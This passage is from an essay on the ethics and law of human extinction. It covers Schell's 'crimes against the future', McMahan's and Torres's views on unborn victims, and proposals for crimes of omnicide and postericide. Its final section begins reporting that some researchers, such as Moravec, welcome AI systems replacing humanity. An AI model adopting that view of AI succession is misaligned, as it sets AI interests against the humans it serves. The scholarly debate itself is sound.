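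This is a good argument against anyone who wants to end humanity for a human purpose, but it does not prove that extinction would be a loss. Schell wrote that we can't simply call the end of the world bad, because good and bad belong to human life. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that the loss of future generations would be even greater than the loss of everyone alive. He also conceded that animals share many of our needs and desires. If a dog can enjoy its food, some things would still be good after humans were gone.

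### Crimes against the future

Arendt used Kant's phrase "radical evil" for the crimes of Hitler's Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union, which she thought people could neither punish properly nor forgive. Schell suggested how such crimes differ from ordinary murder. After a murder, the victim's family can mourn and a court can try the killer. Schell thought these responses partly redeem the death, though they do not undo it. In his view, evil becomes radical when it also damages or destroys the community that could respond.

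If killers destroy an entire people, they also destroy most of those who would have mourned the dead, sought justice or remembered what happened. Outsiders can make up for some of this, as the Allies did when they tried the leading Nazis. If all of mankind is killed, no outsiders remain, and Schell concluded that the only possible response to extinction is to prevent it.

He grouped extinction with two smaller kinds of destruction:

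- Genocide eliminates one people and, with it, part of the variety of mankind. Schell called it an extinction within mankind and thought the Holocaust was the closest thing to a precursor of human extinction.
- The end of civilisation leaves people alive but breaks the links between their past and their future.

He called all three "crimes against the future" because they attack the biological or cultural inheritance that each generation passes to the next. He also drew a direct link to genocide, arguing that the superpowers' war plans already amounted to intended genocide against each other, whether or not extinction followed as a side effect. He recalled that Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, told his men they were fighting battles that "future generations will not have to fight again", which would also be true of a war that left no future generations.

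The grouping accounts for losses that a count of the dead leaves out. If two massacres kill the same number of people, but one also wipes out a language and everyone who could teach it, that one destroys more. But Schell did not say how much of an inheritance a crime must attack to belong in the group. Burning a great library damages what one generation passes to the next, yet few people would class it with genocide.

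After a genocide or the collapse of civilisation, people go on being born, and some of them will grow up without the culture or security they might have had. It makes sense to call them victims. Extinction would leave no one in that position, so classing it among "crimes against the future" leaves open whom it would wrong.

### Jaspers and the sacrifice of humanity

Karl Jaspers argued in *The Future of Mankind* (1958) that freedom matters more than mere survival. In a passage that *The Fate of the Earth* quotes, he allowed that "individual life as well as all life" could be staked and sacrificed for a life worth living. He was extending the old and respected idea that a person may give up their own life for a principle. Socrates accepted death rather than betray his conscience, and many people admire soldiers who die for their country's freedom.

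Schell agreed with Socrates but denied that mankind could follow his example. Socrates claimed authority only over his own life, and he thought of his defiance as a service to Athens. Unlike a person, mankind has no others to die for. The leaders of one or two countries would also make the decision for everyone, so an ideal of self-sacrifice would become "a principle of aggression by a few against all".

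The point about aggression is convincing, but the point about there being nobody to die for is weaker, because Jaspers wrote of risking life as well as sacrificing it. If a government risks extinction to prevent a worldwide tyranny and the gamble succeeds, there will be people to enjoy their freedom. So Schell showed that deliberately sacrificing humanity would be pointless, but not that running any risk of extinction would be. The remaining objection to the gamble is that a few people take it with the lives of billions who never agreed.

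Schell also rejected the opposite view, that anything is permitted if it prevents extinction. He had seen both superpowers use peace as an excuse for repression during the détente of the 1970s. The Soviet authorities accused critics of wrecking détente, and President Nixon presented his violations of the Constitution as a small sacrifice for a "structure of peace". Schell expected much worse from governments that claimed to be defending human survival.

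Schell's most demanding claim was that extinction would be wrong even if everyone alive agreed to it, since it would cancel "the unconsulted and completely innocent future generations". Not everyone alive could agree to be killed, because babies can't consent. But all adults could decide not to have children, and the children already alive could make the same choice when they grew up. Humanity would then end within about a century without anyone being killed or forced.

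The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick would have sided with Schell. He saw nothing wrong with celibacy in an individual, but he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Both men have to explain who the victim would be. Schell admitted that extinction "doesn't seem to happen to anybody", since the living would be dead and the unborn could not miss a life they never had.

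### Equivalence and further loss

One response is to accept that there is no victim and no further wrong. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls this the equivalence view and distinguishes going extinct, the process by which people die out, from being extinct, the condition afterwards. On the equivalence view, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct, while the further-loss view holds that being extinct is also bad.

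Torres illustrates the difference with a graph of a disaster that kills more and more people. Both sides agree that the disaster becomes worse with each death. When deaths reach 100% of humanity, the line levels off on the equivalence view, because nobody is left to suffer from the absence of people. On the further-loss view, it jumps by an amount that depends on how much someone thinks the future would have been worth.

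Philosophers have reached the equivalence view through different arguments. Jan Narveson, a utilitarian, thinks an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody. It would not be bad for anyone if people freely chose to have no children, so he concludes that there is no duty to keep the human race going.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns starts from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, in which an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

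1. It would prevent many people from being born.
2. It would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation.
3. It would cause existing people pain or death.
4. It would cause them psychological trauma.

She accepts only the last two, because only people who exist at some time can have grounds for rejecting a principle. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object that this restriction is an added assumption and that nothing in contractualism itself prevents possible people from having a claim to exist. Even if they are right, someone still has to explain how a person who never exists could have such a claim.

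Torres also holds the equivalence view, with some qualifications, and argues that it gives people ample reason to prevent a catastrophe. A nuclear war that killed everyone would have the highest possible death toll. It might also cause a new kind of suffering, because people could no longer comfort each other with the thought that life would go on elsewhere. The equivalence view therefore condemns nuclear omnicide as severely as anything ever done. It differs from Schell's view mainly on peaceful and voluntary extinction.

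The further-loss view also has difficulties, especially for people who measure the loss by counting future lives. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years, assuming about five billion people at a time, each living for a century. The eight billion people alive today equal about one in 62,500 of that number. If all these lives count equally, the killing of everyone now alive would be a tiny part of what makes omnicide wrong.

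Some philosophers accept something close to this. In a passage Torres quotes, Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage wrote that billions of painful deaths would be "by far, not the worst thing about human extinction". But most people would find it strange to tell a dying person that the real tragedy was that strangers would not exist in a million years. Schell also thought the loss of future people was greater, but he relied on several other arguments and did not treat people as units to add up.

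### McMahan's reply to the missing victim

In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), the American philosopher Jefferson McMahan made the fullest early attempt to answer the objection. He was arguing against the deterrence policy of the time. He supposed that if the United States gave up its nuclear weapons, the risk of nuclear war would fall and the risk of Soviet domination would rise. How much extra risk of domination is acceptable depends on how much worse nuclear war would be than domination. If war would be ten times worse, reducing its chance by one percentage point would justify an increase of up to ten points in the risk of domination.

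This argument becomes stronger the worse the war would be for future generations. McMahan concluded that nuclear disarmament with a strong conventional defence would be better than existing policy, though he left open whether a very small nuclear arsenal might be better still. His probability estimates were guesses, as he partly admitted, but the argument about future people does not depend on them.

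A defender of deterrence could reply that future people would suffer under Soviet rule, whereas nobody suffers from never existing. Concern for future people would then be a reason to risk extinction. McMahan answered with an argument of Parfit's:

1. Soviet rule would change which people met and married, and when they conceived children.
2. A child conceived at a different time would be a different person.
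3. Eventually, nobody alive would have existed without Soviet rule.
4. If these people had lives worth living, Soviet rule would not have made them worse off, because otherwise they would never have lived.

If only people who are made worse off can be wronged, Soviet rule would wrong hardly anyone in the distant future. Yet defenders of deterrence wanted to spare future generations from it. McMahan concluded that their reason must be impersonal, or about how good the future is rather than what happens to particular people. He thought that, from an impersonal point of view, the existence of future people surely matters more than whether they avoid Soviet rule.

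He then attacked the principle behind the objection, that an act can't be wrong unless it is bad, or worse, for someone. He called this the Complainant Requirement. He imagined a policy that gives people living now small benefits but lowers the quality of life for later generations. Like Soviet rule, the policy changes who is born, so the later people can't complain that it made them worse off. Nobody is worse off and some people are better off, but adopting the policy still seems wrong.

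This example is a serious problem for the Complainant Requirement, but it does not prove that extinction would be a further loss, because it compares two futures that both contain people. Someone could think that whoever lives later should inherit a decent world, but deny that anyone has to live later. That position would condemn the selfish policy and still allow everyone to stop having children.

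McMahan argued separately for a duty to create people. Almost everyone agrees that it would be wrong to have a child who would certainly live in constant agony, and he thought the best explanation is that this would harm the child. If a life of agony can harm the person who lives it, he reasoned, a good life must benefit the person who lives it. Since there is a moral reason to benefit people, there is some reason to create happy people. He did not claim that this reason outweighs all others, so it would not oblige every couple to have as many children as possible.

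A critic can answer that the two cases differ because there will be someone to pity if parents have the suffering child, but nobody to pity if they do not have the happy one. McMahan needs his example of the selfish policy to make this difference seem unimportant, and it is not quite strong enough.

McMahan himself saw that benefits to the unborn could not fully explain what is wrong with extinction. He imagined settling a second planet as pleasant as the earth, which would double the number of future people. If extinction were wrong only because it denied future people life, then leaving that planet empty would be as bad as letting humanity die out, which hardly anyone believes.

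McMahan added that extinction is much worse because it would take away much of the meaning of existing people's lives and end the development of human culture. In his notes he credited these ideas to *The Fate of the Earth* and withdrew a criticism he had made in a 1982 review. He still thought Schell had left his most important assumptions undefended.

### Dennis Wrong's objections

The sociologist Dennis Wrong (1983) reviewed Schell's book in *Partisan Review*. He praised its description of nuclear destruction but disliked its tone, which reminded him of environmentalist campaigns and the pastoral style of *The New Yorker*. He made three points about the unborn and human survival.

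The first was that Schell's insistence on the wrong done to people who will never live recalled the rhetoric of opponents of abortion. The danger is real, because if each possible person had a claim to be born, every couple who used contraception would wrong somebody. Schell can avoid this result because he was concerned with the end of all births, not with any particular birth that fails to happen. But then he can't describe the unborn as though each were an innocent person who is denied birth by extinction.

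Wrong's second point was half a joke. If the survival of the species matters so much, he asked, why not send a few selected people to a remote island such as Tristan da Cunha, with historical records but no physics textbooks? He admitted that this was irrelevant from Schell's standpoint, but such a refuge could save mankind from the second death while billions of people still died. A nuclear war that leaves survivors, which on present evidence is the more likely kind, therefore has to be condemned for the ordinary wrong of mass killing rather than the special wrong of extinction.

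Wrong's third point was that Schell valued survival so highly that surrender to the Soviet Union would become acceptable, although Schell denied intending this. The inference is probably correct. Schell wrote that people must never put anything in human life above the life of mankind, so if the only choice were between surrender and a serious risk of extinction, he would have to choose surrender. McMahan openly accepted a similar ranking. Whether this is a fault depends on whether one thinks foreign rule would be worse than a nuclear war. The people of Eastern Europe, who lived under Soviet domination for four decades, mostly found their lives worth living.

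### Which arguments need unborn victims

It is very hard to show that anyone can wrong a person who never exists, so it matters how much of Schell's case depends on that claim.

| Schell's argument | Who loses | Does it need unborn victims? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction cancels all future generations | People never born | Yes |
| Extinction is wrong even if everyone alive agrees | People never born | Yes |
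| Extinction destroys the common world | The living, whose work comes to nothing | No |
| The danger of extinction spoils life now | The living | No |
| Radical evil destroys those who could respond | The people killed | No |
| A few leaders may not sacrifice everyone | The people killed without their consent | No |
| Every human purpose needs living people | Nobody in particular | No |

Schell himself eventually turned to the living to answer the question of who experiences extinction: "we the living experience it, now and in all the moments of our lives". Like a person's own death, extinction affects people before it arrives. He thought people who go on building the means of their own destruction become dull and cold towards life, including the small events of their own days.

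The economist Partha Dasgupta considers this the best part of the essay. In an extract from *On Natural Capital* (2026) published by Literary Hub, he writes that Schell "made not one false move in philosophical reasoning" there, a much more favorable view than McMahan's. Dasgupta finds it cold to measure extinction by the lost well-being of people who would never exist. He prefers Schell's idea that the lives of the living would lose value if nobody came after them. Schell gave the example of the artist, whose work assumes a future audience.

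Dasgupta extends the idea to people who make no art or discoveries. Parents teach their children family stories, rituals and values, partly because they want these things to survive. Future people therefore do something for us by continuing what we care about.

This argument has a gap, because it seems to depend on what people know. If humanity ended without warning, nobody would have despaired about it beforehand. Schell also complained that most people had ignored the nuclear danger for 36 years, which makes it hard to believe that the danger filled every moment of their lives. He could reply that this indifference was part of the damage, but that would be very difficult to prove.

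The gap is smaller if people can lose something without knowing it. Suppose a woman spends her life building a school and dies happy, and the next day someone burns it down. She is never disappointed, but her life's work has still failed. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler makes a related point, that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last. An unexpected nuclear war that killed everyone would destroy almost everything people had wanted to last.

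None of this applies to a world in which everyone freely decides to have no children, because those people would knowingly give up their own hopes for the future. To call their decision wrong, Schell would have to argue either that the unborn can be victims or, as McMahan further claims, that human culture is valuable apart from anyone's interests. Omnicide is different because it would kill more than eight billion people, most of whom had no say in it.

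## Comparing omnicide with genocide and crimes against humanity

Killing everyone would be mass murder under existing law, so a separate crime of omnicide is useful only if it covers acts or identifies a wrong that existing law does not.

The table compares four offences. Courts can already try people for genocide and crimes against humanity. Omnicide is not yet a crime, although some writers want to make it one. *Endangering Humanity* (2017), by the political theorist Catriona McKinnon, proposes a crime of postericide to punish conduct that puts humanity in danger of near extinction.

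| | Genocide | Crimes against humanity | Omnicide | Postericide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Victim** | A national, ethnic, racial or religious group | Civilians of any kind | Every human being | Everyone whose security the danger damages, now or later |
| **Required state of mind** | Intent to destroy the group as such | Knowledge that the act is part of a larger attack on civilians | None in the broad sense of the word; intention in a 2021 proposal | Intention or recklessness |
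| **Required act** | Killing, or one of four other listed acts | Murder, extermination or another listed act, within a widespread or systematic attack | Killing everyone | Systematic conduct of a kind that could bring about near extinction |
| **Would anyone remain to judge it?** | Yes, survivors and outsiders | Yes, survivors and outsiders | Not if it succeeds | Yes, because the crime is complete before anyone dies |

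Suppose the United States and Russia fight an all-out nuclear war, each aiming at the other's missile silos, airfields and command posts. Smoke from the fires ruins harvests around the world, and a family in Kenya starves. These deaths are not genocide, because neither country was trying to destroy Kenyans as a group, and they are hard to call a crime against humanity, because neither country attacked Kenyans.

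The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law classes deliberate attacks on civilians as crimes against humanity, which would cover a nuclear strike aimed at the people of Moscow or New York. For a family in Kenya harmed by nuclear winter, the closest existing offence is probably the war crime of launching an attack while knowing that it will do clearly excessive harm to civilians. But a commander who thought nuclear winter was unproven could say he did not know the attack would cause such harm.

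### Reasons for going beyond genocide

In 1961 the political theorist Hans Morgenthau complained that people saw nuclear death as "only a quantitative extension of the mass destruction of the past" (quoted in Lewis-Jones, 2025, *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*). He thought nuclear weapons had changed the meaning of human existence. This is a large claim, but it leaves open which features of the act are new, and other writers were more specific.

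Omnicide, unlike genocide, does not single out a group. In 1961, the UN General Assembly described nuclear war as directed against "mankind in general" as well as the enemy. A later commentary, Warrior Maven's *Do nuclear weapons have pure military significance*, suggests that the weapons may not be selective enough even for genocide. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that the ban on genocide would be relevant only if whoever used them intended to destroy a group as such.

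Omnicide singles out no group, which is also a problem for some theories of crimes against humanity. The philosopher Larry May compares humanity to a club, which has an interest in its members not being harmed. But McKinnon points out that, on May's theory, an attack harms humanity as a whole only if the attackers choose their victims for belonging to a smaller group. Endangering every human being would then not harm humanity, although persecuting one village for its religion would. May allows for exceptions and mentions Hiroshima. McKinnon sensibly drops this part of May's theory and prefers the view of Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman, who define international crimes by widespread or systematic violations of basic rights. On their view, the lack of a targeted group is a good reason not to call omnicide genocide, but no reason to separate it from crimes against humanity.

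Somerville and Krieger both stressed that omnicide would also kill its perpetrators. People who commit genocide usually expect to gain something, such as land or power, whereas nobody would survive omnicide to gain anything. This makes omnicide stranger, but no worse for the victims. If a man shoots his family and then himself, the killings are still legally murder, and nobody has needed a separate offence for them. The perpetrators' deaths matter mainly because they make punishment impossible.

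Anders gave the reason that matters most in law, that the end of humanity may be a side effect nobody wants. Genocide requires a purpose, so unintended deaths cannot amount to it, however many there are. McKinnon later addressed this problem directly by making recklessness enough for guilt.

Schell was also the main writer to stress the unborn. The astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) wrote that some people thought the gap between killing several hundred million people and killing everyone was "only a matter of one order of magnitude", or roughly a factor of ten. He thought it was much larger, because he also counted the people who would never be born. Genocide prevents births too, but other peoples still have children afterwards.

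Finally, no court would survive omnicide, so Schell (1982) thought that people could respond to extinction only by preventing it. McKinnon turned this into a legal proposal that places the crime earlier, when someone creates the danger. The lack of a surviving court affects when the law should act more than what it should call the deed. Killing every witness makes a murderer much harder to bring to justice but doesn't make the murder a different crime.

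### Writers who stressed the link with genocide

Other writers thought the similarities mattered more. The Japanese committee that compiled a major study of the damage at Hiroshima and Nagasaki wrote that the killing was "better termed genocide", and then tried several other words, including "biocide" and "earthocide".

The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton and the sociologist Eric Markusen made the fullest comparison in *The Genocidal Mentality* (1990). Lifton had interviewed Hiroshima survivors and, later, doctors who had worked in the Nazi camps. He and Markusen defined a genocidal mentality as a willingness to make, deploy and, if it seems necessary, use weapons known to destroy whole populations. They therefore looked for it in the scientists and strategists who prepared for nuclear war, as well as in people who had already killed.

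Lifton and Markusen found similar psychological habits in Nazi professionals and nuclear planners. One was numbing, in which people stop feeling the meaning of their work. Another was "doubling", Lifton's term for forming a second self that does the killing while the ordinary self carries on with family life. Lifton and Markusen acknowledged that the Nazis carried out their genocide, while most nuclear planners hoped to prevent a war. As a remedy, they proposed a "species mentality", in which people see themselves as members of humanity as well as of a nation.

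The comparison is useful for understanding how decent people can plan mass killing. It is weaker evidence that the crimes are the same, because similar habits of mind can serve very different ends. Surgeons also learn to suppress their feelings while they cut into a patient, but their work differs from a torturer's in its purpose and result.

The philosopher Berel Lang discussed the two ideas together in "Genocide and Omnicide", an essay in the collection *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of Humanity* (1986). In his later book *Act and Idea in the Nazi Genocide*, he treated intention as essential to genocide. If he was right, omnicide closely resembles genocide when a person sets out to kill all of humanity, but much less so when a government enters a nuclear war unintentionally.

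Anyone who sees omnicide as the extreme form of genocide might prefer to add humanity to the list of groups protected by the existing definition. This would cover someone who deliberately tried to kill everyone. To cover an accidental nuclear war, lawmakers would also have to remove the requirement of intent, which would turn genocide into a different crime. Courts could then convict people of genocide for deaths they never wanted, and this would weaken a term meant for deliberate destruction.

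### Two declarations by the United Nations

Governments came closest to declaring a crime of this kind in the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the prohibition of the use of nuclear and thermo-nuclear weapons* (1961), or resolution 1653. The declaration said that any state using nuclear weapons would be "committing a crime against mankind and civilization". It gave two reasons that go beyond the ordinary laws of war: using these weapons would "exceed even the scope of war", and the effects would reach peoples who had no part in the war.

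The resolution passed on 24 November 1961 with 55 votes in favour, 20 against and 26 abstentions. Support had fallen since the committee vote, which the record of the UN General Assembly's *1063rd Plenary Meeting* (1961) gives as 60 to 16, with 25 abstentions. The United States, Britain and France voted against. The Soviet Union, the only other country with nuclear weapons at the time, voted in favour, less than a month after testing the largest bomb ever exploded.

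The declaration was broader than a ban on omnicide because it covered any use of nuclear weapons, even a single small bomb dropped on a warship far from land. But it fell well short of a criminal law, because it treated states rather than individuals as offenders and specified no state of mind, court or penalty. The Assembly evidently knew that more was needed, since it asked the Secretary-General to consult governments about a special conference to sign a binding convention.

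Twenty years later the Soviet Union proposed a second declaration, *Prevention of Nuclear Catastrophe* (1981), which became resolution 36/100. The draft stated that "States and statesmen" who used nuclear weapons first would be committing "the gravest crime against humanity". Unlike the first declaration, it accused individual leaders. But it applied only to first use, so a leader who ended humanity with a retaliatory strike would not have been guilty. This limit suited the Soviet Union, because NATO relied on the option of using nuclear weapons first to stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe.

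The UN General Assembly adopted the *Declaration on the Prevention of Nuclear Catastrophe* (1981) on 9 December 1981 by 82 votes to 19, with 41 abstentions. Both the number of votes in favour and the number of UN members had risen since 1961, and both times only slightly more than half of the members voted yes.

Declarations like these are recommendations and do not bind states. They can help show that states accept a rule as law, but in 1996 the International Court of Justice found that the General Assembly's resolutions on nuclear weapons did not show this, because so many states had opposed them or abstained. A binding ban on using, threatening to use and possessing nuclear weapons came only in 2017, with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no state with nuclear weapons has joined.

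In *Nuclear Weapons and International Law*, the criminologist Matthew Lippman (1986) called for another declaration, on the "Crime of Nuclear Humancide". He modelled the word "humancide" on "genocide" and defined it as the killing of humanity. He believed that decades of arms treaties had failed and feared that American strategists had come to see nuclear weapons as a way to fight and win a limited war. He wanted the declaration to be a first step towards outlawing the use and possession of nuclear weapons.

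Lippman's offence has the same problem as Somerville's slogan, since its name refers to killing everyone but its definition does not require that. By the figures he cites, exploding half of the American and Soviet arsenals would immediately kill about 750 million people, less than a sixth of those then alive. Owning a single bomb would also have made a state guilty of the offence.

### McKinnon's postericide

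McKinnon avoids this mismatch by making the danger itself the crime. Someone commits postericide by "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". To convict a person, a prosecutor would have to show the following:

- The conduct was of a type that creates an "extinction mechanism", or makes an existing one worse.
- The accused intended the danger, or knew that it was impermissible and went ahead anyway.
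- If a state or company carried out the conduct, as McKinnon expects in most cases, the accused was closely enough connected with it to share the blame.

Nobody has to die for the offence to be committed. McKinnon compares it to drunk driving, where the police do not need to wait for a crash, or even prove that this particular driver would have had one, because driving drunk is a dangerous type of conduct. Domestic law has many offences like this, but McKinnon finds no international crime that consists of creating a danger.

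She also believes that all existing international crimes require intention. The main definitions do require intention or knowledge, but under the Rome Statute a military commander can also be guilty of crimes committed by troops he failed to control, if he should have known what they were doing.

Recklessness is enough for McKinnon because a reckless person knows of a serious danger to others, knows the reasons against imposing it, and does not let those reasons guide what they do. Following the legal philosopher Antony Duff, she says that a person who acts with the purpose of imposing a danger attacks the victims, while a reckless person endangers them, and that both are wrongs. In practice, a law that required intention would also miss most of the danger, since hardly anyone with the power to destroy humanity is likely to want to.

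The alcohol limit for drivers comes from accident statistics, and there are none for extinction. McKinnon deals with this by borrowing a test from the philosopher Henry Shue. People should stop worrying about the exact probability of a disaster if three conditions hold:

1. The possible loss is massive.
2. The way it would happen is well understood, and the conditions for it are building up.
3. Preventing it would not cost too much.

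The second condition improves on Schell's argument from infinite stakes, because it gives people a reason to ignore far-fetched dangers. Nuclear war may not clearly satisfy it, though, because scientists still disagree about how much smoke would reach the stratosphere.

McKinnon could have argued that near extinction is bad because it might lead to complete extinction, but then she would have had to show why extinction is bad. She considers several explanations, including the loss of future knowledge and Samuel Scheffler's view that our own projects depend on people living after us. She thinks some of them may be true, but international criminal law does not exist to protect the progress of knowledge.

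She therefore relies on human security, which includes reliable access to food and health care as well as freedom from violence. Security also depends on expectations, because being safe today is worth little to someone who has good reason to think that most of their future will be dangerous. People living through a near extinction would lose both their present safety and any reliable hope of future safety. They would be actual victims, so a prosecutor would not have to argue that anyone had wronged the unborn.

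This is the best feature of the proposal, but "near extinction" needs a clearer definition. McKinnon rightly rejects a fixed number of survivors as the threshold. A few thousand people might be safe if a benevolent AI looked after them and managed their reproduction, while a much larger population could be dying out fast. She asks instead whether a mechanism is at work that could wipe out humanity. But in one passage this mechanism must be able to end the species if it continues, while in another it need only be able to reduce the world's population quickly.

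A nuclear winter would fit the second description, because billions of people might starve. It might not fit the first, because the smoke would clear after some years and more than a billion people could survive. A defence lawyer would insist on the first description, but McKinnon probably needs the second, because nuclear winter is one of her examples of a global catastrophe.

It would also be hard to decide whom to prosecute. In one of McKinnon's examples, a multinational company sprays reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool a world that has warmed by 4°C. The spraying works for decades, and governments cut their emissions more slowly than they had planned. Then a financial crash destroys the company, the spraying stops abruptly and total warming jumps to 7°C or more. The executives wanted profits, the scientists wanted the technology to work and the governments wanted time.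 McKinnon deliberately does not say who is at fault.

She excludes ordinary people. She does not regard everyday conduct such as driving to work as wrongful, even though it adds to climate change. She also concludes that people who freely choose not to have children do not violate anyone's right to security, even if humanity dwindles as a result. Security, she suggests, is a public good like clean air, which people enjoy together and nobody owes to each person separately.

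### Torres's crime of omnicide

Torres, the historian of the idea of human extinction, proposed a narrower offence in *International criminal law and the future of humanity: A Theory of the Crime of Omnicide* (2021). Torres defines omnicide as the intentional destruction of humanity and calls for a specialised convention against it. The paper provides a foundation for later research but not a complete theory of the crime.

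Torres argues that omnicide is not a special case of either genocide or crimes against humanity. The argument for urgency is that emerging technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses could allow many governments, groups and perhaps individuals to end humanity on their own. In 1961, only a few governments had weapons that might have been able to do so.

A person acting alone best illustrates the gap in existing law. A biologist who believes that humanity should not exist might secretly build a virus to kill everyone. Crimes against humanity must further the policy of a state or an organisation, and she would be acting for neither. A prosecutor could try to charge her with genocide by arguing that anyone who wants all people dead must also want every nation destroyed. But the definition of genocide might not cover her larger aim, because she has no interest in nations as such.

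Ordinary law would still make murder and attempted murder crimes everywhere, and since 2004 a binding UN Security Council resolution has required states to outlaw the possession of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons by private groups and individuals. A convention on omnicide would therefore add little to the charges a well-run state could bring against the biologist. It could do more where a state was unable or unwilling to act. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law notes that the Genocide Convention obliges states to prevent the crime as well as punish it. A similar treaty on omnicide could oblige them to share evidence and hand over suspects.

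Torres's definition leaves out recklessness, while McKinnon's covers it but groups it with deliberate attacks. The law could have two offences, using Torres's definition for people who want humanity to end and McKinnon's for people who knowingly risk its survival, just as most countries have separate laws against murder and dangerous driving.

### Newer proposals

Recent campaigns for new international crimes have focused on harms other than omnicide. In July 2026 the legal news service JURIST (2026) published a proposal for a crime of "Mass Destruction", meaning the deliberate ruin of homes, schools and other civilian infrastructure without military necessity, which could also apply outside an armed conflict. The proposal describes such destruction as a way of "breaking spirits", so that civilians lose the will to resist. Because this is a crime against survivors, a law against it could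 accompany a law against omnicide but not replace one.

The negotiations on a treaty against crimes against humanity offer a more direct opening. Governments had until April 2026 to submit amendments for the UN Secretariat's official compilation, but they could suggest changes throughout the process (Human Rights Watch, 2025). A government could therefore still propose a clause on endangering humanity. Adding one would be quicker than negotiating a new convention, but supporters of the treaty may not want to put it at risk for an offence that has never occurred.

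Lewis-Jones writes about policy rather than criminal law. He argues for "existential security", which treats humanity as a single group whose survival matters, and he wants the great powers to seek security together rather than against one another. He thinks this will succeed only if governments see human survival as part of their own national security. Any new crime would probably depend on the same condition, because governments would have to sign the treaty creating it.

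### Whether existing crimes are enough

*Reading Lemkin Today* (2025) contrasts Lemkin with Hersch Lauterpacht, who helped bring crimes against humanity into law. Lauterpacht believed that the law should protect individuals, not groups, and he regarded the mass extermination of civilians as a crime against humanity. By his reasoning, omnicide would be more than eight billion killings of individuals, each of which the law already forbids, so he would have seen little need for another crime defined by the size of the group destroyed.

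The existing charge of extermination would cover a government that deliberately exterminated humanity, so the number of deaths alone is not a convincing reason to create a new crime. But that charge does not clearly cover the lone biologist, the starving family in Kenya, or a government that takes a reckless chance and is lucky. A new offence would be most useful in those cases.

In *Genocide as a Category Mistake*, the historian A. Dirk Moses (2023) criticises the preoccupation with genocide as the "crime of crimes", because civilians also need protection from mass violence that does not fit the definition. Putting omnicide above genocide could make this problem worse. A nuclear war that killed 400 million people might seem like a lesser offence because most people survived. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by allowing the same maximum penalty for all these crimes, but they could not control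 how people talk about them.

### Punishing people who are ready to die

The threat of prison will not deter a person who expects to die along with everyone else. This objection is sound for a determined believer in human extinction, and no change in the law will resolve it.

However, not everyone who might help to end humanity expects to die. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, was preparing for a final war that it believed its members would survive. Leaders of nuclear states have bunkers. Even someone who wants to die may need help from engineers, suppliers and financiers. These people usually have families and careers, so the threat of prosecution may well influence them.

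Criminal law can also stop people who do not fear punishment. The police can arrest a man for plotting a bombing, and prison keeps him away from his materials. This is the main argument for acting before the crime, and it is much stronger for omnicide than for other crimes because no one could act afterward. Aum Shinrikyo had already killed people with nerve gas in another city nine months before the subway attack. Japan had laws against murder, so it needed better investigation more than new laws.

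A new crime may also be valuable for what it expresses. Hamilton (2025) argues that expressive power is the main benefit of making ecocide an international crime, and that lawmakers must therefore be clear about which message they want to send. McKinnon, again following Duff, sees trials as a way for the human community to hold its members to account. A clear message might encourage an officer to refuse an order or an engineer to report a colleague. But there is no evidence yet of how much difference it would make, and it would not help an officer who has only minutes to decide.

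McKinnon raises the possibility that her law could do harm. The people who endanger humanity may be rich and powerful, and if they feared prosecution, they might go to great lengths to hide what they were doing, which would make the danger worse. A new offence might also weaken the already fragile system of international criminal law. These are good reasons to encourage people to report dangerous work early, for instance by promising them lighter penalties.

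### Making deterrence a crime

For nuclear states, the most serious objection to a law against omnicide is that it might make every government that practises deterrence a criminal. Some writers would welcome this. Avery argues that keeping nuclear weapons with the intention of using them in some circumstances amounts to intending genocide. Lippman wanted possession itself to be illegal.

Avery moves too quickly from a conditional intention to an unconditional one. A homeowner who threatens to shoot any burglar does not intend to shoot anyone if no burglar comes, and he may make the threat to keep burglars away. His threat might still be wrong, especially if the shot would also kill the neighbours, but it isn't the same as planning a killing. Most nuclear threats are also probably not genocidal in the legal sense, since the states making them usually want to stop an attack, not to destroy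 a people as such.

The answer to the objection depends on which new crime lawmakers choose. Torres's offence would not cover deterrence, because no nuclear government is known to want everyone dead. Postericide might cover it, because keeping thousands of warheads ready to fire is systematic conduct, and governments know it is dangerous. A defendant could reply that the danger was justified because giving up the weapons would have made war more likely. The court would then have to decide whether deterrence works, which historians and strategists have debated for eighty years.

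Some of the evidence would count against the defendant. Lewis-Jones cites a series of war games of a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan, in which three of the fifteen rounds ended in a nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. A government that studied such results could hardly claim to be unaware of the danger, even though war games are not forecasts. The defendant's policy would also have to be compared with realistic alternatives. McMahan (1986) observed that every policy carries some risk of both nuclear war and foreign domination, so no choice of policy is simply a choice between the two.

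Lawmakers could forbid particular practices that add a great deal of danger for little protection, without criminalizing nuclear deterrence as a whole. Good candidates include launching missiles in response to a warning, before anyone has confirmed an attack, and building a weapon designed to spread deadly fallout over the whole world. A government could give up both and still be able to retaliate.

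Even this narrower rule would need the consent of the states with nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine do not belong to the International Criminal Court. The other two, Britain and France, voted against the 1961 declaration even though it was not binding.

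## Judging the replacement of humanity by AI

No government has ever said it wanted a nuclear war to end humanity, but some well-known researchers and business people have said they would welcome AI systems replacing humanity. Hardly any of them want to kill people, and some think the right kind of machine would continue humanity rather than end it.

### Who welcomes AI successors

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, presented the best-known early version of the idea in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He expected machines to match human beings within a century and then surpass them, and he thought people could be proud of such descendants. He imagined that the machines would work for us for a time and then leave to seek their own fortunes, while humanity faded away like an aged parent.

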